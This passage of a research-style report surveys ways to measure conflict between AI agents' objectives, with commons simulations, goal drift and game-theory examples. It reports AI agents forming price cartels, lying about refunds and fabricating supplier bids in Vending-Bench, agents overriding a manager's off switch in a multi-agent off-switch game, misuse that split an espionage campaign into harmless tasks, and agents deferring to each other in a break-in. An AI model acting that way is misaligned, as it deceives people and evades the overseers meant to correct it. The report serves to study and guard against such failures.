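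The index equals the correlation when both agents' payoffs vary by the same amount, as they do in all four tables. Otherwise, the index depends on the units used for each agent's payoffs. If one agent's payoffs are always ten times the other's, the correlation is still 1, but the index is about 0.2.

### When a correlation of zero is misleading

Suppose two coding agents review each other's work. Each agent's changes go live only if the other approves them, and approving costs nothing. If A is approving and B is rejecting, the payoffs are:

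| Both take A | First A, second B | First B, second A | Both take B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

This table has the same four pairs of numbers as the neutral table in a different order, so the correlation is again 0. But here each agent's payoff depends only on the other agent's action, while in the neutral table it depends only on the agent's own. Correlation therefore doesn't distinguish agents whose payoffs depend entirely on each other from agents that don't affect each other's payoffs.

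A simple remedy is to report both the correlation and the largest change in one agent's payoff that the other can cause while the first agent's action stays the same.

| Table | Correlation | Largest change the other agent can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | +1 | 2 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed | −1 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.69 | 4 |
| Mutual review | 0 | 2 |

Only a zero in the last column shows that a pair is neutral.

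Like PACIFISTA's distances, the correlation has the same value in both directions. Suppose the agent that deletes old log files gets 1 for deleting them and 0 otherwise, and the agent that needs them gets the reverse. The correlation is −1, as in pure conflict, even though the second agent cannot affect the first.

In *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, a 2021 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor proposed payoff correlation and others objected that it is symmetric. Vanessa Kosoy suggested a directional measure, which takes the first agent's action as given and scores the second agent's action from 0, the worst it could have done for the first, to 1, the best. If the first agent shows restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, the second can leave it with a payoff of 0 or 3, so grabbing scores 0 and restraint scores 1. The score measures how one agent treated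 another, so it is more useful for judging behaviour in a test than for comparing objectives beforehand. It is undefined for a neutral pair, because the second agent's best and worst actions give the first the same payoff.

Another problem is that correlation depends on how likely each outcome is. The figure of −0.69 applies when all four outcomes are equally likely. If both agents restrain 45% of the time, both grab 45% of the time, and each agent grabs alone 5% of the time, the correlation rises to +0.19, even though the payoffs and the temptation to grab are the same. If both agents always grab, their payoffs never vary, so the correlation is undefined.

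Correlations between agents' payoffs in logs are especially hard to interpret. Suppose two agents with neutral objectives use the same unreliable server, so that both succeed 45% of the time, both fail 45% of the time, and only one succeeds the rest of the time. Their payoffs have a correlation of 0.8, but neither agent helps the other. It is safer to start from a table that covers every combination of actions, give the outcomes equal weight, and then check how much the correlation changes under more realistic weights.

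### The shared part and the opposed part

A correlation has no units, so it can't show how much the agents stand to gain or lose. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, use a split that can. The shared part of an outcome is half the sum of the two payoffs, and both agents receive it. The opposed part is half the difference, which one agent gains and the other loses. Adding the two parts together gives back the original payoffs. For the prisoner's dilemma, the split is:

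| Outcome | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Only the second grabs | (0, 5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (−2.5, 2.5) |
| Only the first grabs | (5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, −2.5) |
| Both grab | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

An agent that grabs while the other restrains itself gains 2.5 in the opposed part and loses 0.5 in the shared part. If both grab, the opposed part returns to zero and the shared part is 1 for each agent instead of 3. Competing over the opposed part therefore leaves both agents worse off by reducing the shared part.

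Kalai and Kalai use the split to calculate a fair settlement called the coco value (short for cooperative-competitive). The agents choose the outcome with the largest shared part. They then treat the opposed part as a separate zero-sum game, and the agent that would win it receives a payment from the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared part is at most 3 and neither agent would win the zero-sum game, so each gets 3 with no payment between them.

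A four-page version, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, has a less symmetrical example. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. If the first went to the beach and the second to the airport, they would make $600 and $80, for a total of $680 instead of $400. The shared part of that outcome is half the total, or $340 each. In the opposed game, the first vendor goes to the beach and the second limits its loss by going there too, which adds $100 to the first vendor's share and takes $100 from the second's. The settlement is therefore $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second. To reach it, the first vendor takes the beach and pays the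 second $160 a day to stay away.

The correlation between the vendors' payoffs is only about −0.04, so anyone relying on it would think they had little reason to talk. Correlation can also overstate a conflict, as it does with the retailer's holiday toys. Suppose that buying the disputed $15,000 of toys would bring in $6,000 of profit, which counts for the inventory agent, and cost $500 in interest, which counts against the cash-flow agent. There are only two outcomes and each agent prefers a different one, so the correlation is −1. But the shared part is $2,750 if the retailer buys the toys and zero if it doesn't. The retailer should buy them, and could adjust the cash-flow agent's target to allow it.

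The split works only if both payoffs are in the same unit, such as dollars. In the opposed table, tripling the second agent's payoffs changes (1, −1) to (1, −3) and (−1, 1) to (−1, 3). The shared part is then −1 in some outcomes and +1 in others, so a pure conflict seems to contain a common interest. The settlement also requires that the agents can make binding agreements and pay each other. If one organisation owns both agents, it can usually skip the payment and choose the outcome with the largest shared part.

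A table can also have an opposed part without any conflict between the agents. The neutral table has one because one agent sometimes gets 2 while the other gets 0, even though neither caused the other's result.

### Whether the agents will settle down

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, divide a game into three parts instead of two. They first remove the nonstrategic part, which an agent cannot influence. This is the agent's average payoff over its own actions, calculated separately for each action of the other agent. In the mutual review table, the average is 2 if the other agent approves and 0 if it rejects, and subtracting these averages leaves only zeros. In the neutral table, the average is 1 whatever the other agent does. The nonstrategic part therefore differs between the two tables, which correlation cannot distinguish.

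After this step, only each agent's incentive to change its own action remains, and it has two parts. The potential part contains the incentives that fit a single common score, which rises whenever either agent makes a change that benefits itself. The harmonic part contains the incentives that lead the agents through a cycle of outcomes. The opposed table is entirely harmonic, because in every outcome one of the agents would rather switch.

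The size of the harmonic part can understate conflict, even though Candogan and colleagues describe that part as representing the conflicts between players' interests. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has no harmonic part. Its common score can be set at 0 when both agents restrain themselves, 2 when one grabs and 3 when both do, so that each agent's gain from switching to grabbing equals the rise in the score. The harm from grabbing is in the nonstrategic part, where an agent's average payoff falls from 4 to 0.5 when the other starts grabbing.

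The decomposition is better for predicting what the agents will do over time. In a game with no harmonic part, agents that take turns improving their own position eventually reach an outcome that neither wants to leave, though it may be a bad one. A game with only a harmonic part usually has no such outcome when each agent plays a fixed action, so two agents might keep undoing each other's changes for as long as they run. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses this idea to define a score that is zero for harmonic games, and studies how the score relates to when learning agents settle.

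### Distances between reward functions

Many AI systems learn from a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the system takes. Researchers have developed ways to measure how much two reward functions differ, and these could in principle be used to compare two agents' objectives.

Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because very different numbers can reward the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which behaviour is best. Nor does a bonus for getting closer to the goal, if the agent loses the bonus when it moves away again. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of change. It works in three steps:

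1. Adjust both reward functions so that bonuses of this kind cancel out.
2. Choose a range of possible steps and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across them.
3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance.

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance limits how much of its own reward an agent could lose by following the best strategy for the other reward function. The guarantee depends on measuring the distance over a range of steps that covers those the agents would actually take.

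Comparing rewards as well as behaviour is useful because two different objectives can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the agent goes there, as the user wants. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

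*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a small EPIC distance can still allow a large loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst the agent could do in its environment. It proposes a family of distances that also account for what each action leads to. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all strategies in the same order, and it gives both lower and upper bounds on the worst possible loss. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the actual loss correlated at 0.86 with a STARC distance and 0.78 with EPIC. The drawback is that one has to know how the environment responds to actions, or at least be able to sample its responses.

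Neither distance measures conflict. Skalse and colleagues compared several reward functions with the true one for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target:

| Reward function | Estimated STARC distance from the true one |
|---|---|
| The same, with bonuses that change nothing | 0.90 |
| A second, less important target added | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| The exact opposite | 1.71 |

The first distance should be zero and is this large because of noise in the estimate, but the order is as expected. A random reward is far from the true one because the two are about different things. The objectives of the retailer's onboarding and inventory agents would be far apart for the same reason, although the agents hardly affect each other.

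A small distance doesn't rule out conflict either. As with PACIFISTA, the two Lisbon flight assistants would have a distance of zero if each had the reward "1 if my user has a seat". The two functions become opposites only if someone rewrites them in terms of which person gets the seat. Even then, the distance reflects what would happen if one agent acted on the other's objective, not what happens when both act at once. Skalse and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work.

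The distances are more useful when one agent is replacing another. A developer who retrains an agent and has access to both reward functions could use the distances to check whether the new function ranks strategies in roughly the same way as the old one.

### Scoring a whole population

All the measures so far compare two agents. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) score a whole group of people and AI agents by adapting a model of public controversy. They divide life into "problem areas", and each agent has at most one goal in each area. In the simplest case, where different goals exclude each other, the score for an area is the chance that two agents picked at random have different goals. If five of ten coding agents want a backend in Rust, three want Go and two want TypeScript, 31 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the score is 0.69.

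The full model allows for degrees of conflict and importance. For each pair of agents in an area, the calculation is:

pair score = c × √(w₁ × w₂)

Here c is how likely the two goals are to be incompatible, and w₁ and w₂ are how much each agent cares about the area, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for the area is the average over all pairs, and the overall score is the average over all areas.

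Kierans and colleagues illustrate this with a customer, a shop and the shop's recommender system. For household goods, the customer's objective is to avoid impulse buying (weight 0.6), the shop's is to move stock (0.7) and the recommender's is to maximise the value of the basket (1.0). They set the conflict at 0.5 between customer and shop, 0.9 between customer and recommender, and 0.3 between shop and recommender. The pair scores are 0.32, 0.70 and 0.25, which average 0.42. For groceries, where all three conflicts are 0.1, the score is 0.09. The overall score, the average of the two, is 0.26. The separate scores are more informative than this average because they show that the recommender needs attention when it sells household goods but not when it sells groceries.

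Their other case, taken from the driving simulator CARLA, is a self-driving car that unexpectedly meets a pedestrian. The eight problem areas are events that the simulator penalises, such as hitting a pedestrian or running a red light. Kierans and colleagues based the car's weights on those penalties and estimated the pedestrian's. Both the car and the pedestrian want to avoid every event, but the researchers assumed that the two might conflict over how. They then varied the mix of cars and pedestrians in a population of 1,000. The score was highest when the two groups were equal in size, and it stayed low even when the researchers set every conflict to its maximum.

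That low score comes from averaging. With the study's weights, an equal mix and maximum conflict give an overall score of about 0.11, but the score for hitting a pedestrian is about 0.35. The average obscures this potentially fatal conflict because it includes seven other areas that matter little to pedestrians. The study also calculates its scores from assumed conflicts rather than observations of cars or pedestrians, so it shows how the formula behaves, not how much the two groups actually conflict.

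The formula has other odd properties. If an agent doesn't care about an area, its weight there is zero, and so is the score for any pair that includes it. The agent that deletes log files has no interest in fault-tracing, so its conflict with the agent that needs those files would score zero. The score also depends on the size of the group. Three agents that want three different languages for the backend score 1, while 300 agents in three equal camps score 0.67 because agents in the same camp agree, even though the dispute is no easier to settle. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats conflict as symmetric and leaves out differences in power and the ways goals can help each other.

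### Choosing a measure

| Decision | Measure | What one must know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pair needs a closer look | Payoff correlation, with the largest change each agent can cause the other | Each agent's payoff for every combination of actions |
| Whether an agreement or a change of targets would pay, and how much | Shared and opposed parts | The same payoffs in a common unit |
| Whether two agents are likely to keep undoing each other's work | Potential and harmonic parts | How much each agent gains by changing its own action, in comparable units |
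| Whether one agent can replace another | EPIC or STARC distance | Both reward functions and, for STARC, how the environment responds |
| Where a large group is most divided | Kierans and colleagues' score for each area | Every agent's goal, the conflict between each pair of goals, and how much each agent cares |

For most deployers, the shared and opposed parts are probably the most useful, because they are expressed in money. But few pairs justify the work, because two agents with five possible actions each can produce 25 outcomes, and somebody has to estimate two payoffs for each outcome. This is worth doing only for pairs with a −2 or −3 in the matrix, or with effects in both directions, and only for the two or three actions that matter most. The matrix scores cannot serve as payoffs because they are ranks.

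None of these numbers predicts how good the outcome will be. Two agents with a correlation of +1 can still choose different file formats. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* separates how well agents' objectives are aligned from how capable the agents are, and studies how the two together affect the people the agents act for. The payoffs also describe only the stated objectives, and only testing can reveal whether an agent's actual preferences differ.

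The inputs are usually guesses, so it helps to calculate the correlation with both an optimistic and a pessimistic guess. In the toy retailer example, the correlation was −1 because the inventory agent gained from the purchase and the cash-flow agent lost. If demand is weak and the extra toys lose $2,000 instead of earning $6,000, the purchase leaves both agents worse off and the correlation is +1, so the retailer would learn more from a better forecast than from a better measure of conflict.

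## Conflicts that a pair-by-pair comparison misses

Each cell of a comparison matrix describes two agents as if the others were idle. Even if every record and score is correct, the matrix can therefore miss a joint conflict, meaning one that appears only when three or more agents are at work.

Suppose the retailer pays for 100 units of computing a day, which its inventory, pricing and onboarding agents share. On most days they need far less. But on the Monday before the holiday sale, the inventory agent has to redo its forecasts, the pricing agent has to reprice every toy, and the onboarding agent has to set up 30 temporary staff. Each agent needs 40 units. Any two need 80, which is within the limit, but all three need 120.

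The matrix has zeros in both directions between the onboarding agent and each of the other two, and those scores are correct for each pair alone. But when all three agents are busy, the last to start gets 20 units instead of 40. If the onboarding agent starts last, some of the temporary staff cannot work on their first morning. If it starts first, another agent gets too little. In both cases, the onboarding agent is part of a conflict that the pairwise scores do not show.

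The matrix covers effects in a given setting, and the third agent is arguably part of that setting. Once the onboarding agent has used its 40 units, only 60 remain, and the inventory and pricing agents conflict over those. Someone could record this as a boundary condition for that pair, but only if they thought of the onboarding agent first. In a group of ten agents, every pair has eight possible third agents.

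Joint conflicts can arise from the order in which agents act, as well as from quantities. Suppose the cash-flow agent sets the month's budget after seeing the planned orders, the inventory agent plans orders after seeing the new prices, and the pricing agent sets prices after seeing the budget. Any two of these rules are compatible, but when all three apply, each agent waits for another and none can act. Logical methods can detect such a loop because they can test three or more goals at once, but somebody has to decide which goals to test together.

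### How often a conflict needs more than two parties

Ten agents form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three, and 1,013 groups of two or more (2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible selections, minus the empty one and the ten single agents). Fifty agents form 19,600 groups of three and over a quadrillion groups in all. Nobody can check all of these, so it matters how many conflicts arise only among three or more agents. There seems to be no published figure on this for AI agents.

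The nearest evidence is about software faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once for a program to fail. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two, and a tester who tries every pair of settings will find the fault. They reviewed earlier studies, including these:

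| Software | Failures that testing all pairs would find | Most conditions any failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices (109 cases) | 97% | 4 |
| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and Apache server | More than 70% | No more than 6 |
| Planning software on a NASA spacecraft | Over 80% of two kinds of planning bug, about half of engine and interface bugs | Not studied |

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, and none of the failures they reviewed needed more than six conditions to occur together. Five years later, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had still not seen one that needed seven. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions.

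This gives some reason to expect that most conflicts between agents are simple too, but the analogy is loose. The conditions in these studies are details such as input values, and a conflict between two agents can depend on several of those. The clash over holiday toys has three conditions (two agents and a month in which demand exceeds the budget), but it still appears in the matrix because its cell includes a boundary condition.

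The software figures are too optimistic in other ways. Each test of a program with 20 inputs sets all 20, so even a test plan designed to cover pairs will include many larger combinations by chance. A comparison of two agents on paper leaves the other agents out completely. Conflicts over a shared pool can also require more than six agents. If ten agents each need 11 of the 100 units, any nine of them fit, using 99, and the conflict appears only with the tenth. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that their approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. Many conflicts between agents depend on order, including the one that ended with purchase orders for $9,999.

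### Pools that refill

Some shared resources recover if the agents leave enough behind. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models leave enough, using a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons are left, the fish die out. The agents succeed if the fish last 12 months.

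Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or ten tons each. If each agent takes 15 tons instead, the group takes 75, the remaining 25 double to 50, and the next month's catch empties the lake. Examining the agents in pairs would not reveal this problem, because the lake would refill completely every month if only two or three of them were fishing.

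Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Most models failed in every run. When a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

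These models are now very old, and nobody seems to have published a run of the same game with the flagship models of late 2026. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results and found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Later researchers have changed the game, so their survival rates are not comparable with GovSim's, but their results show which conditions cause trouble.

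One conflict that a pair-by-pair comparison misses comes from unequal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of $120 that doubled after each round. When all four had the same rights, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool in every run. Borah then let one agent move last and take everything that remained. GPT-4o still always preserved the pool, and o3 did so in 40% of runs, but the other four models, including GPT-5, never did. Each condition had only five runs, and the game was gentler than GovSim because agents also earned something from what they left in the pool. Still, a deployer could reasonably conclude that no agent should have permission to use up a shared resource alone.

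Another is scarcity. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity running. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. All three models preserved the reserve when total demand was at or below its maximum refill rate. When demand was higher, they overdrew the reserve and had less energy later. The agents could have avoided this by cutting some of their demand. The researchers calculated that even self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they gave enough weight to the future. However, the agents could not communicate, and two of the three models were small, cheap ones.

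Letting agents make their own rules does not seem to solve scarcity. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a version of GovSim could write and enforce fishing rules. This raised the share of runs in which everyone survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when there were too few fish for everyone. The agents proposed rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those rules down.

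Newer models can also fail by leaving a resource idle. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave nine agents one job each and a choice of two servers. One server had room for six jobs and the other for two, so eight jobs could finish. When the agents learned that the larger server had just recovered from a failure, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose it in each of 24 runs, so only six jobs finished. An agent that switched to the smaller server would have been certain to finish its job, rather than having a two-in-three chance. All five models in the study left capacity unused, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

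Any two of these agents would have fitted on the larger server. Comparing each type of agent with itself only once, however many copies there are, is a shortcut for large groups that would miss this conflict. The agents crowded together because they were copies with the same information. Ezaki and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out their requests and finished more jobs when each was given a different number, even with no instructions about using it.

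### Competition for useful means

An objective record lists the resources an agent uses, but not what it would do with more of them. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some things, such as staying in operation, are useful for almost any goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that an agent also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. Money, computing power and access are useful for many goals too, so two agents with unrelated final goals may compete for the same resources.

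The retailer's pricing agent has no interest in new staff. But with more computing it could try out more prices, and every unit it takes is one that the onboarding agent can't use. For this to become a real conflict, four things must be true:

- More computing improves the prices enough to be worth getting.
- There isn't enough for both agents.
- The pricing agent is able to take more than its share.
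- It plans far enough ahead to do so, and nothing in its instructions or training holds it back.

The first condition often fails because many tasks have an end. The onboarding agent needs no more laptops once everyone has one, and the pricing agent is supposed to stop when the day's prices are set.

Critics can also object that an agent may not pursue something just because it would be useful. The shared token budget in *Worse Together* is a good test of this, because the researchers' projects had little in common except the budget. Some models did stop other users' jobs, but most agents in large teams never acted. Paliskara and colleagues also found that larger teams' lower scores were linked especially to tokens spent on jobs that never finished. This looks more like poor organisation than a struggle for resources.

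A third objection is that agents with different goals are often good trading partners. If the pricing agent needs computing power at night and the onboarding agent needs it in the morning, both do better by following a timetable than by competing for it. But they need a way to agree on the timetable and a reason to keep to it.

Anderson expects the problem to grow as agents' goals become more ambitious, because such goals require more computing and permissions and give an agent more reason to recruit or coerce other agents. Anderson considers the evidence from the Hugging Face break-in mixed. The agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck, which fits the argument, but the group kept to the modest goal of finding the answers to its own evaluation.

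The argument is a weak guide to what today's agents will do, but it gives deployers a good reason to limit each agent's use of money, computing and access, even if that agent's goal seems unrelated to everyone else's.

### Accepting correction alone but not together

A group of agents can also behave differently from its members even when the members have identical objectives. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this for corrigibility, meaning that an agent allows people to correct it or switch it off.

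The analysis starts with one agent that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. If the agent is unsure whether its action would do good, waiting is valuable, because the person will probably stop a harmful action. But people make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough will prefer to act without asking.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same company. Each can launch its campaign by overriding the marketing manager's off switch, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. Both agents care only about the company's profit, but they disagree about which campaign would be profitable. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, the first campaign gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn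 alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. The table shows the profit the first agent expects, then the profit the second expects.

| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | (−0.10, 0.10) | (0.41, 0.03) | (0.48, −0.48) |
| First waits | (−0.18, 0.39) | (0.39, 0.40) | (0.49, 0.01) |
| First scraps | (−0.48, 0.48) | (0.01, 0.49) | (0, 0) |

If the second agent scraps its campaign, the first prefers waiting to launching (0.49 against 0.48). The same is true with the roles reversed, so each agent accepts correction when it is the only one active. But if the second agent waits, the first does better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). The second then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03), and neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Both have overridden the manager, and both expect a lower profit than if they had both waited.

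The reason is that an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Comparing objectives would not reveal this failure, because the agents have the same objective and their actual payoffs have a correlation of +1. They disagree only in their beliefs. The failure requires only two agents, so it is not a joint conflict, but the matrix cannot represent it.

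The result depends on several assumptions. The agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and don't revise their own. They can also override the off switch, which a deployer should try to prevent anyway. The manager must be fallible, because one who always chose the most profitable option would give the agents no reason to avoid waiting.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the profit from both campaigns is the sum of what each would earn alone, any number of agents that accept correction individually will also accept it as a group. So the company might avoid the problem by giving each campaign its own budget. In the example, the agents only barely prefer to wait when alone, but the researchers report the same effect with many other ways of combining the payoffs. They did not test any language models.

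An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, in which two countries' agents detect the same cyber threat. If both wait for approval, each gets 6, and if both act without it, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Agrawal and colleagues point out that mutual suspicion is then enough to make both agents bypass their overseers.

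A group of agents can also do harm that none of its members would do alone. Anderson describes how a hacking group used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Comparing those tasks in pairs would probably have shown only that they fitted together well.

### Why pairs are still the place to start

One argument for the matrix is that it catches most conflicts with a small fraction of the work needed to check larger groups. The software evidence makes "most" plausible for AI agents, but it is still a guess. A stronger argument is that one can look for many of the remaining conflicts without listing groups.

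If the most that all the agents might need from a shared resource at once is within its limit, no group of them can run out, so one sum replaces 1,013 separate checks. The retailer's total is 120 units against a limit of 100, so the next step is to check whether the busy days coincide. They do here, because the retailer hires temporary staff for the sale. If a resource refills, the total should be compared with its refill rate. In GovSim, for example, five agents could take 75 tons from a lake of 100 and still ruin it.

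Every copy of an agent has to count separately in these sums. Drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent it has to wait for also makes loops easy to find.

Sums and arrow diagrams would not have revealed that nine agents would crowd onto one server, or that two advertising agents would override their manager. These failures depend on what the agents believe and how they make decisions, so finding them requires running all the agents together, preferably with the workload of the Monday before the holiday sale.

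## Testing whether agents behave as their written objectives suggest

Running the agents together also tests whether each one works towards the objective in its record, which every comparison of the records assumes. An agent's stated objective is the one in its instructions, metrics or contract, while its pursued objective is the one its behaviour works towards. If the two differ, a comparison matrix that accurately reflects the records can still be wrong about the agents.

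Sometimes an agent follows its instructions too literally. The retailer's onboarding agent has to maximise the share of new staff who are fully set up on their first day. When laptops arrive late, it could keep its score at 100% by postponing people's start dates, and nothing in its record forbids this. A more careful record would help, but nobody can list every unwelcome way to meet a target.

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report lists sensitivity to the phrasing of a prompt among the known weaknesses of agents built on language models. Their 2025 report suggests testing for this by rewording each agent's prompt without changing its meaning and seeing whether the agents' joint behaviour changes.

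### Goal drift

An agent can also start out pursuing its stated objective and gradually abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a goal in a simulated trading task, then exposed some to competing goals in their environment and had others temporarily pursue a different goal as a means to their original one. They scored how far each agent's choices departed from a neutral baseline, which helps distinguish drift from incompetence at trading.

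All the agents drifted more when the task was long and required them to adapt, and when they were under adversarial pressure, but the amount of drift varied widely between agents. The best one, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some extra software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Agents seem to drift partly because they increasingly continue patterns in their own history as that history grows. If the retailer's cash-flow agent has spent three weeks delaying orders during a cash shortage, it might keep delaying them after the shortage ends because that is the pattern in its history.

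Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goal, and in August 2026 Reid and colleagues still listed losing track of long tasks as a weakness. An hour's test therefore gives little evidence about an agent that will run for three months. It makes sense to test the agents late in a long task, just after a change that should alter their behaviour.

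### Cartels in a vending machine business

Training can give an agent habits that no record describes. The best-documented case comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, manages stock and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, a related simulation, several agents run competing businesses and can message and trade with one another.

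Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did well by forming price cartels, lying about paying refunds and using their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives part of the explanation. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed that training for Opus 4.8.

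| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training in business skills and resisting adversarial agents | Yes | No |
| Deception and power-seeking, apart from price-fixing | Yes | Andon Labs found none |
| Price-fixing | Yes | Yes, but less often |
| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2, maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |

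Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, so Anderson goes too far in writing that the bad behaviours, including the cartels, disappeared once Anthropic removed the training. In one run, it considered whether it might be reported for collusion, went ahead, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly".

The change also reduced earnings. Opus 4.8 sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high. But the missing training may not explain the whole fall in earnings. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as at high effort, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost information as a result.

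Two successive models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the change came from this one piece of training. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards the earlier models. In other simulations by the company, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to cartels, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids.

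It is debatable whether any of this shows a gap between stated and pursued objectives. The simulation's instructions told the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, and forming a cartel serves that goal, so the instructions could be as much to blame as the training. But Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 behaved differently with the same stated objective, so no one could have predicted either model's behaviour from a record of that objective. A deployer who switches to a new model should repeat the tests even if every record stays the same.

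Other kinds of training may leave agents with other habits, such as deferring to other agents. Anderson reports that OpenAI had trained agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks. OpenAI believes this training made them more likely to defer to other agents and played an important part in the Hugging Face break-in. An agent with that habit might drop its own principal's task when another agent proposes a different one.

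### Asking agents to choose between outcomes

A cheap way to look for such habits is to ask the agent what it prefers. Psychologists have long used choices between payoffs for oneself and for someone else to measure what they call social value orientation, and researchers now use similar tests on language models. For the retailer's inventory agent, the options might be:

| Option | Points for the inventory agent | Points for the cash-flow agent |
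|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 10 |

An agent that chooses A over B is prosocial, because it gives up 20 points so that the other agent gets 30 more. An agent that chooses B over A but is indifferent between A and C is individualistic, because it cares only about its own score. An agent that chooses C over A is competitive, because it lowers the other agent's score without raising its own. Reid and colleagues suggest treating the results as an early warning of power-seeking or unintended objectives.

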